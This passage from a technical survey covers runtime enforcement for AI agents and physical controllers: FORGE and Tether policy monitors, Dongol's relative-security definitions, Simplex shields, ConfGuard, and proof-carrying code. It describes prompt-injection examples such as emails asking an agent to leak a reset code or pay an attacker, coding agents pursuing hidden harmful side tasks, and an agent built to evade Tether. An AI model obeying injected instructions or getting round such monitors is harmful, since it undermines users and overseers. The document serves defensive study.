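This kind of label tracking can partly replace the assistant's rule about personal data. A designer could mark certain files as personal and forbid any email that depends on them from going to an unapproved address. FORGE could enforce this by tracking where the email's text may have come from, without interpreting what it says. The tracking over-approximates, because FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the conversation so far. Even a harmless reply therefore counts as personal once the model has read a personal file. The extra arrows this adds to the graph cause unnecessary refusals, but leaving out a real dependency can let a forbidden email through.

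Plain Datalog has no "not", which FORGE needs for rules such as "deny the request if there is no approval". FORGE uses stratified negation, which requires the rules to be in layers. The engine works out all approvals in a lower layer before a higher layer can use the absence of one. No fact can then depend on its own absence, and evaluation still ends with a single result in time polynomial in the number of facts. FORGE's rules can also call outside code, including classifiers, whose errors the logic can't correct. Some analysis is possible before deployment, such as a search for contradictory rules, but it is incomplete when the rules are recursive.

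Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text meant to redirect an agent from its task. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence. In all the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
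|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Reminder and a list of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Reminder and FORGE with strict label rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Reminder and FORGE with rules about each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict rules come from an earlier system, FIDES, and forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. This stops most attacks, but it also cuts the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes from 83.7% to 33.2%. Under the argument rules, approval depends instead on whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The agent completes nearly twice as many harmless tasks as under the strict rules, and the difference in successful attacks is within the variation between runs. It still completes about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than with the reminder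 alone.

The benchmark also counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempted the attacker's action and FORGE blocked it. Without these blocked attacks, the success rates fall to 0.3% for the strict rules and 0.2% for the argument rules. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Refusals can also help an agent. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies of an airline and a shop into Datalog. With FORGE enforcing these rules, the average share of tasks completed by three newer models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. An agent that proposed a forbidden cancellation received an explanation and could correct itself. A typical decision took less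 than a millisecond.

### Running a command before deciding

FORGE and Cedar depend on tool calls whose names and arguments show what the calls do. A coding agent often has a command line, where it can run any program. A command that starts a Python script shows little about which files the script will open, and by Rice's theorem no general method can determine which ones from the script's text.

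*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google DeepMind that runs a command first and decides afterwards whether to approve it. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the computer's real files. The command can read those files, but its changes go into a temporary directory, and a proxy holds any request to another computer. Tether therefore needs to check only a single run, which Rice's theorem does not prevent. The method resembles the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues, which hold actions back until they have confirmed that a sequence is valid.

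While the command runs, Tether records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or start another program. It translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A monitor written in Lean compares these actions with the rules. If the rules permit all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them. The proxy has to decide about each network request while the command is still running, so it checks everything the command has done up to that point and then forwards or drops the request.

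The monitor's memory consists mainly of labels. Every file has a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity label (Trusted or Untrusted). The agent has labels as well, which reflect the strictest material it has read so far. If σ(r) is the label of file r and T is the agent's label, the updates for reading a file r and for copying a file s to a place d are

$$\text{read: } T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r) \qquad\quad \text{copy: } \sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup loc(d)$$

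The operator ⊔ combines two labels by taking the stricter value of each kind, and loc(d) is the label of the folder that contains d. Copying a secret file makes the copy secret but doesn't change the agent's label, because the file's contents never appeared in the agent's conversation.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may upload a status report to an outside website but may not upload the company's inventory. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and the report with the label Public. The agent issues three commands:

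| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload | Sensitive | refuse | Sensitive |

The first and last commands are identical, so an engine that evaluates each request on its own must give both the same decision. Dogwood can distinguish them if its log records the copy, but only within a limited period, 24 hours by default. It also needs a separate pattern for every sequence of copying actions. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule for a single copy no longer applies. With three kinds of copying action, covering every chain of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of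 five would still not be covered. In Tether, the label passes from copy to copy, so one rule covers chains of any length.

System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not what it did with the data in between. Tether therefore over-approximates by assuming that if a script reads one file and then writes another, data passed from the first to the second.

The 24 rules used in Tether's tests, with their many lists of exceptions, were long enough to contain mistakes. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that the rules guarantee seven broader properties, for example that Secret data never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step, verified them. The proofs cover every finite sequence of abstract actions, but they do not show that Tether translates system calls into abstract actions correctly. The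 researchers tested that translation by moving files in many randomly chosen ways and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones.

This translation is therefore part of Tether's trusted base. The base also includes the operating system's kernel, the tool that traces system calls, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. That is far more code than Anderson's panel would have considered small enough to analyse completely. The initial labels must also be right, because Tether will let an agent upload a confidential file that someone has labelled Public.

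### How well Tether did

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. In the adversarial runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its normal work. MonitoringBenchHonest provided 199 adversarial and 218 harmless runs, and LinuxArena provided 145 adversarial and 1,372 harmless ones. Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs. It also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% of those from LinuxArena.

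These 1,934 runs included only those in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers left out runs they couldn't replay or whose outside services they couldn't imitate. Among the runs they could replay, they report that 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required someone to judge the content. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may flow. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases, which Tether could detect and block but whose effects it could not trace. Sistla and colleagues do not state clearly whether these percentages refer to all replayable runs or only to those outside the main test. Either way, a perfect score on runs Tether could fully trace is little evidence of how well it handles attacks that depend on content.

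The false alarms are also hard to interpret. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 contained edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, and 7 contacted computers that the task hadn't mentioned. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 refusals as correct. The other 17 involved commands such as a search through all files, which opens confidential files even if it never uses their contents. But the researchers refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks until the rules stopped blocking too many harmless ones, and they don't describe a separate set of runs for the final test. A new user's rules might therefore cause more false alarms.

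Even a low false-alarm rate matters if attacks are rare. Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs overall in these tests. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 is an attack, there will be about 47 false alarms for every attack.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews proposed commands. With its default settings, Auto Mode stopped 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's rules supplied as text, it stopped 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, a lower false-alarm rate than Tether's. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. The comparison favours Tether because the test leaves out attacks that only a judge of content could catch.

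The researchers also had another AI agent try to get around Tether, again using only actions that Tether models. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. After the researchers fixed the gaps in tracing that these attempts exposed, the agent no longer succeeded. Each successful attempt pointed to a particular fault in the code that they could repair, which is seldom true when a language model misjudges a command. But the result shows only that this agent found no further gaps.

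Tether also has limits that better tracing would not remove. It enforces only safety properties, and it can't guarantee secrecy exactly, because secrecy is a hyperproperty. Other limits are specific to the prototype, which traces slowly and so far can read encrypted web traffic only when that traffic goes to the tests' simulated websites.

### Comparison with an agent that cannot be injected

The results for FORGE and Tether depend on the attacks in each benchmark, and an attacker can always try a new one. A proof could cover every attack of a given kind, but it needs a definition of a successful attack. Strict secrecy, under which nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's data, is too demanding because a useful assistant that replies to meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free.

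Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes to compare the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the model in the reference agent never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. A leak here is a pair of runs, τ₁ and τ₂, in which the attacker does the same thing but observes something different, so that the attacker learns something about the user's secrets:

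$$Act(\tau_1) = Act(\tau_2) \;\wedge\; Obs(\tau_1) \neq Obs(\tau_2)$$

For every such pair, the reference agent must have a pair of runs that starts from the same memory, involves the same secrets and is also a leak. The attacker's input may differ in the reference runs.

Suppose the user has authorised the agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email says "send your calendar", and the model sends it. This doesn't violate Dongol's definition of relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the email adds "also include the reset code", and the model sends a password reset code, the agent is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent reveal that code.

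The definition requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a well-known defence against prompt injection, creates such a plan by fixing the sequence of steps from the user's request. Untrusted content can then supply data for those steps but cannot add new ones. In Dongol's model, a trusted planner likewise writes the plan, but an injected instruction may cause the agent to make extra tool calls, which the monitor has to handle.

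Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use once the agent first reads untrusted content. Every plan is then relatively secure, whichever instructions the model obeys. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses. The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. The monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read anything untrusted, so it is about as simple as the automaton for the revocation rule.

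Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a system that checks proofs by computer. Several verdicts show that small changes to a monitor can affect security. In one group of examples, the plan tells the monitor when to withdraw the "send" tool. If the monitor waits until the agent has read both an untrusted email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late, because the agent may hold private data from an earlier session. Only withdrawing the tool before the agent reads the email is secure against every behaviour the theorem covers.

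User approval can fail in a similar way. If approving a reply permits the next "send" call whatever it contains, an injected call can use the approval to send private data, and the monitor then refuses the real reply. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the injected call can't send anything else. A small leak remains for an attacker who can time the messages. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early, so the attacker can infer that the two match.

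The simple monitor from the theorem also limits what the agent can do. An assistant that loses its "send" tool when it reads an email can summarise the email but not answer it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the tool too. Even a monitor that refuses everything satisfies relative security, so designers have to measure usefulness separately, as Palumbo and colleagues did.

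An injected instruction can also do harm without leaking anything. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, therefore applies the same comparison to an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains the instruction "also pay Mallory £1000", an agent that obeys it fails, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. The agent also fails if it obeys an instruction to delete the email afterwards. But if it obeys the instruction "change the payee to Mallory", it passes, since an ordinary invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have had the same effect. The fault lies in the plan to pay whoever is named on the invoice, and the comparison does not count faults that the reference agent shares.

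An agent can pass the tests for leaks and for actions and still be vulnerable, because each test may match its behaviour to a different run of the reference agent. In Dongol's example, a support desk uses a model to check customers' credentials, and an injection makes the model accept anyone. A stronger test, which Dongol calls relative robustness, requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions, and the support desk fails it. The theorem about withdrawing tools also holds for this test.

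These theorems do not apply to agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, as is usual in command-line coding agents. Such an agent does not fix a plan before it reads untrusted input, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

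## Safety filters for machines steered by AI

A safety filter for a physical machine has to intervene while the machine can still avoid breaking a rule. If the filter blocks a car's next steering command, the car keeps moving, and it may already be too close to an obstacle to stop. By contrast, when a gate blocks an agent's email, the email stays unsent and nothing else changes.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no command can now prevent it. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule at this moment from the smaller set of safe states, from which a controller can go on satisfying it. If the car can brake at rate a and is at distance d from the wall, a speed v is safe only if

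$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

If a machine can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has 50 metres to stop, its speed limit is about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres an hour.

Some F-16 fighter jets have this kind of filter. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The filter then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was a person, but the same design works for a neural network because the filter uses only the state of the aircraft and what the aircraft can still do.

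### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified backup controller and a rule for switching between them. "Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture" (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while a system is running. Lui Sha, one of those colleagues, set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), a student of Sha's, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

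*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or alter any. A simple check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

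Steering commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only where the command leads. The filter rejects a command that might put the machine in a state from which a simpler backup controller could not recover, and lets the machine carry out any other. In the Boeing 777, which follows this principle, the newer, more complex control software is meant to stay within the conditions that the backup can handle. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have over 25 years of service.

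The switch to the backup must happen while the backup can still recover the machine. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the machine can move in one control period, and have the system switch once the machine leaves the smaller set. Switching back too soon can also cause trouble, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a minimum time under the backup to let the machine settle.

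### Shielding as a game

Simplex does not specify how to find the recoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes them automatically for a world with finitely many states. The method is meant to protect systems that learn by trial and error, which may otherwise try something disastrous before learning to avoid it.

The method needs two finite automata, one for the safety property and one for a rough model of how the world can respond to each action. Together these define a game. In each turn, the environment chooses any observation the model allows, and then the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state.

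The algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not forbidden. In each round it removes the states in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no action leading back into the set:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \forall l\ \exists a\ \ \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

Here l is the environment's move, a is the controller's action, and δ gives the next state. Because there are finitely many states, the removals eventually stop. In every state that remains, the controller has a safe action whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a remaining state. It can give the learner a list of these actions in advance, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

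Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter each second. Between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second, whether the valve is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

The first round removes the states in which the tank holds 98 or 99 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, since 2 litres could flow in and none out. The second round removes 96 and 97 litres with two seconds to go, because a second later the tank could be in a state that the first round removed. The same reasoning applies to running dry, except that the level can fall by at most 1 litre a second. In whole litres, the limits are:

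| Seconds the valve must stay as it is | Highest safe level, valve open | Lowest safe level, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 (at the moment of switching) | 93 | 4 |

The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres and from closing it when the tank holds less than 4. A tank at 94 litres with the valve closed is still safe, because the controller can leave the valve closed.

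This game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Learners with the shield also found the best policy for the tank sooner than those without it. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

### Too many states

The number of states limits this method. Each additional tank on a shared supply multiplies the number by about 600, so five tanks would need nearly 10¹⁴ states. Designers can leave details that don't affect the rule out of the model, but a less detailed model has to allow for more possible events, so the shield blocks more harmless actions.

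Software can now do much of the modelling for simple simulated worlds. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model and the shield from a small grid world, and the designer chooses how much risk to accept. A shield that accepts some risk allows more actions but no longer guarantees safety. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the learner still slipped into lava a few times during training.

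For a machine with continuous motion, a filter can simulate the backup from the current state instead of listing the states. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it is enough for the simulated path to break no rule and end somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. But the forecast becomes less reliable the longer the manoeuvre takes.

Another common method uses a control barrier function, which gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one that keeps this number from falling below zero. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several such filters for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. A filter can correct the movements without changing the model. But a suitable function is hard to find, and the corrections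 can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set.

### The model, the sensors and the fallback

All these filters depend on a correct model of the world. If the water supply can really deliver 3 litres a second, a tank that starts to fill at 93 litres can reach 102. The shield's guarantee does not cover this case, because the algorithm counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the controller.

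Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how a wrong model affected a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the steering of the untrusted controller and relied on a Simplex filter to keep the robot within that limit. In 4,000 simulated runs that followed the equations behind the filter's guarantee, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, although the filter looked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed up to 3.3 metres with the same look-ahead. Looking half a second ahead reduced this to 0.81 metres, but the researchers found that value by testing, so it lacks the same mathematical support. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. Verifying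 one backup controller in advance took about 100 minutes on a laptop, even though the robot's state consists of only two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading error.

The shield also needs accurate sensors. If the tank's gauge reads 5 litres too low, the shield will allow the valve to open at a true level of 95 litres, and the tank can overflow. A second check doesn't help if it uses the same faulty data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map.

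Finally, there must be a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so its fallback may be to circle at a safe height. Some systems have no fallback. If up to 3 litres a second could flow out of the tank and at most 2 could flow in, no policy could guarantee that it never runs dry. The algorithm would then remove every state, so the designer would learn before using the system that no shield exists, but would not learn of a wrong model or a faulty gauge this way.

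The backup controller also has to run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a machine only if the backup controller and the switching rule run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with other software, an operating system crash can disable both, so the operating system belongs to the trusted base.

### ConfGuard: checking a maintenance agent against physics

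A similar filter can protect decisions about a machine even if a language model doesn't steer the machine directly. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) considers an agent that schedules engine maintenance. A neural network estimates from sensor data how many more cycles an engine will last. The agent then consults the manuals and issues a work order. An attacker can plant instructions in a manual or tamper with the sensor data. The rule engines for software agents can check where a number came from, but not whether it is physically plausible.

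ConfGuard's first gate checks each new estimate of an engine's remaining life against earlier estimates. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use (the system caps all estimates at 125). The gate carries the last 30 accepted estimates forward to the present and takes their median. If the new estimate differs from the median by more than a set tolerance, the case goes to a human planner.

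The operator sets the tolerance by choosing what share of an undisturbed engine's readings may go to a human on average. For a target of 5%, the calibration needs complete records from at least 19 undisturbed engines that resemble the engines in use. On simulated jet-engine data from NASA, the measured share was 2.7%.

The second gate checks the decision. It adds a margin of 27.9 cycles on both sides of the estimate, so an estimate of 70 becomes a range from 42.1 to 97.9. A fixed rule requires immediate maintenance if the whole range is below 25, no action if the whole range is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. If a planted bulletin leads the agent to order an immediate replacement for this engine, the gate rejects the order because the rule requires an inspection. The agent gets one more try before the case goes to a human.

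The researchers tested the gates with Qwen3-14B, a small open model:

| Defence | Planted text succeeded | Sensor tampering succeeded | Normal cases sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 29% | 54% | none |
| First gate only | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| Second gate only | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Both gates | 0% | 12% | 8% |

The zeros for planted text follow from the design, because an attack counts as successful only if it changes the decision the rule requires, and the second gate rejects every such change. The 88% is more informative because it arises when false sensor data make the second gate enforce the wrong decision, even where the model would have chosen a harmless inspection. The 8% in the last column exceeds the target because these tests used only engines that had begun to wear out, and estimates for those engines are noisier.

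The first gate also limits what attackers can do if they know its tolerance. With a single false reading, such an attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance in 4.6% of cases with healthy engines, compared with 52.9% if the gate checked only whether the reading was within a fixed plausible range. A statistical anomaly detector caught every attack of a standard kind, but failed in 50.4% of cases once the attacker adapted to it.

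A patient attacker does much better against ConfGuard. Shifting the readings a little at a time also shifts the accepted estimates that the gate compares them with, which lets the attacker trigger false alarms in 63.8% of cases. Updating these estimates only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can send 96.1% of cases to a human. ConfGuard also does little against planted text that changes only other parts of the work order, such as a part number. The checks take about a tenth of a millisecond, while the language model takes about 23 seconds to answer.

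### Guarding AI with a hierarchy of simpler systems

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general case for such guards. Engineers normally certify a critical component because they understand almost completely how it works, but they can't understand a large neural network that well. Testing can't replace that understanding. Airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, the last of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

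A verified safety filter works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because conventional navigation can locate the drone and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car also needs to know where pedestrians are, and so far only machine learning can recognise them well enough. A verified filter on the car's actions can therefore be no more reliable than the information it receives about the street.

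The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how a car's picture of its surroundings can be wrong. The car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her among vehicle, bicycle, unknown and other, and never correctly predicted her path. Engineers have since found better ways to combine sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to assure that these work correctly.

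Filters that accept rules in ordinary language also depend on interpretation, which can be wrong. *From Words to Safety* (2025) translates such rules into templates that a robot's filter can enforce. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter to follow many written rules and tests how well eleven vision-language models judge whether a robot has failed. Such filters cover more rules than a barrier function for collisions, but they rely on a learned model to detect violations.

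A simpler guard, such as radar with an emergency brake, uses no machine learning but misses many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections. Such a guard may also brake abruptly for a harmless cardboard box.

One proposed solution comes from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within a safe range, and a third, which engineers have verified, shuts it down. In a car, one AI system would drive, a second AI system with a different design would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency system would be the last resort. The second system would only have to prevent most emergencies, not guarantee safety, so that the crude emergency system rarely has to act.

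Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to assume that the two AI systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for every system. Their example is a pedestrian whom another car had thrown under the wheels of a self-driving car, a scene that probably appeared in nobody's training data. If the failures were independent and each system failed once in 10,000 cases, both would fail together only once in 100 million.

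The guarantee therefore depends only on the emergency system, and covers only the hazards that system can detect and avert. Designers can sometimes make those hazards easier to handle by changing the machine's task. For example, an automated shuttle bus on its own track does not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

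## Programs that arrive with a proof of their own safety

Monitors and safety filters work while a system runs. A computer (the host) that receives a program from an untrusted source (the producer) can instead require a proof, before the program starts, that no run will break the host's rules. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) named this method proof-carrying code. Once the host accepts the proof, the program can run at full speed without a monitor. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the host only has to check whether a given text is a valid proof.

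### From program to formula to proof

The host begins by publishing a safety policy with three parts. The precondition lists what the host guarantees when it starts the program, such as which memory the program may use. The condition generator turns any program into a logical formula that is true only if the program never breaks the policy. The proof rules list the permitted reasoning steps.

The producer runs the generator on the program, proves the resulting formula, and sends the program and the proof together. The host runs the generator again on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula. If an attacker altered the program in transit, the formula will usually be different and the old proof will no longer establish it. If the proof is still valid for the host's formula, the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker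 assurance because it shows only who sent a program, and people can sign unsafe programs.

Suppose a host gives a program an array of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a position i in that array. The policy allows the program to read only entries of the array. The program reads the entry after i, if there is one. The generator starts at the last line and works upwards:

| Line | Instruction | What must be true before this line |
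|---|---|---|
| 1 | set j to i + 1 | if i + 1 < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 < n |
| 2 | if j ≥ n, go to line 4 | if j < n, then 0 ≤ j < n |
| 3 | read entry j | 0 ≤ j < n |
| 4 | stop | nothing |

Each kind of instruction has its own rule. For a read, the generator requires that the program be allowed to read that entry. For a test, it adds the outcome of the test as an assumption, and for an assignment, it replaces the variable with its new value. With the host's guarantee added in front, the formula is

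$$\forall i, n:\ 0 \le i < n \Rightarrow (i+1 < n \Rightarrow 0 \le i+1 < n)$$

The proof is short. The formula includes the assumption that i + 1 is less than n, and i + 1 can't be negative because i isn't. Without line 2, the formula would require i + 1 to be less than n for every position i. This is false for the last position, so no proof would exist and the host would reject the program.

The proof rules must also match the processor's arithmetic. In a signed 64-bit register, adding one to the largest possible number gives a negative one. If the host guaranteed only that i is not negative, the program could pass the test on line 2 with a negative j and read outside the array. The safety proof would still be valid for ordinary whole numbers, so Necula and Lee wrote their rules for machine arithmetic.

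### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on each incoming network packet to decide whether an application wants it. They wrote four filters by hand in DEC Alpha assembly language. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small working area, and write only to the working area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter had to finish.

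| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The proof checker was about five pages of C. The program that found the proofs took 5 to 10 seconds for each one, thousands of times as long as checking it, and sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic.

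The standard method at the time, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. BPF filters were about ten times slower than the filters that carried proofs. After 1,200 packets, the fourth filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof. That was a little over a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee recorded.

### The cost of finding a proof

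The host only has to compare each step of a proof with the rules, so checking time grows with the proof's length. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, and no procedure succeeds for every safe program. But the producer can use any tool for the search, even an unreliable one, because a faulty proof fails the check.

Loops are particularly difficult because proving something about them requires the producer to have an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. For a loop that reads an array from beginning to end, the invariant might be that the position is at least 0 and at most n. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand for a looping routine of 39 instructions, and they considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

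Proofs can also become very long. At each test, the generator writes out the condition for the rest of the program twice, once for each outcome, so twenty tests in a row can produce over a million copies. Extra invariants between the tests divide the program into pieces with separate, shorter proofs.

The host therefore rejects some safe programs because nobody finds a short enough proof for them. An extreme case is a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and reads outside its array only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so proving it safe would also prove the conjecture. In ordinary cases, the producer can add a test such as line 2 of the example, which makes the proof easy but slows every run slightly.

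### The eBPF verifier in Linux

BPF's successor, eBPF, lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else. Many network and monitoring tools use it. The programs normally arrive without a proof, so a kernel component called the verifier tries to establish their safety itself. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) notes that eBPF is deliberately not Turing-complete, because the kernel accepts only programs that the verifier can guarantee are harmless.

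*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the verifier works. The verifier follows every path through a program. For each register, one of the processor's small storage slots, it records a range of possible values and whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. For a memory address, it records the block of memory and a range of possible distances from the block's start. If any of these ranges would allow an access outside the block, the verifier refuses the program.

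The verifier also has to make sure that every program ends. *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) reports that early versions of BPF limited a program's length and allowed no loops. The current verifier accepts loops, but it rejects a program if the analysis has to process more than a million instructions, which rules out some programs whose loops would finish quickly. The eBPF Foundation describes a tool that moves this limit to run time by adding a counter that stops the program if the count gets too high.

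The verifier refuses other programs because it tracks each value separately. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the second may use only the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks only that the second record starts somewhere between 0 and 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and refuses the program.

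This over-approximation can make the verifier hard to work with. A compiler can rearrange an acceptable program into one the verifier rejects, without changing what it does. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernel versions also sometimes break eBPF programs that used to work.

The verifier has also approved unsafe programs. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) point to several errors that could let malicious programs through, and some of these errors are listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, write that the verifier's complexity and frequent updates keep introducing such errors. Researchers had verified parts of it by 2024, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found no comprehensive formal investigation of the whole. One part researchers examined is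 the code that tracks values. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports that some of this code's operations gave wrong results on their own, although a later step corrected them.

### Proofs for the cases the verifier cannot settle

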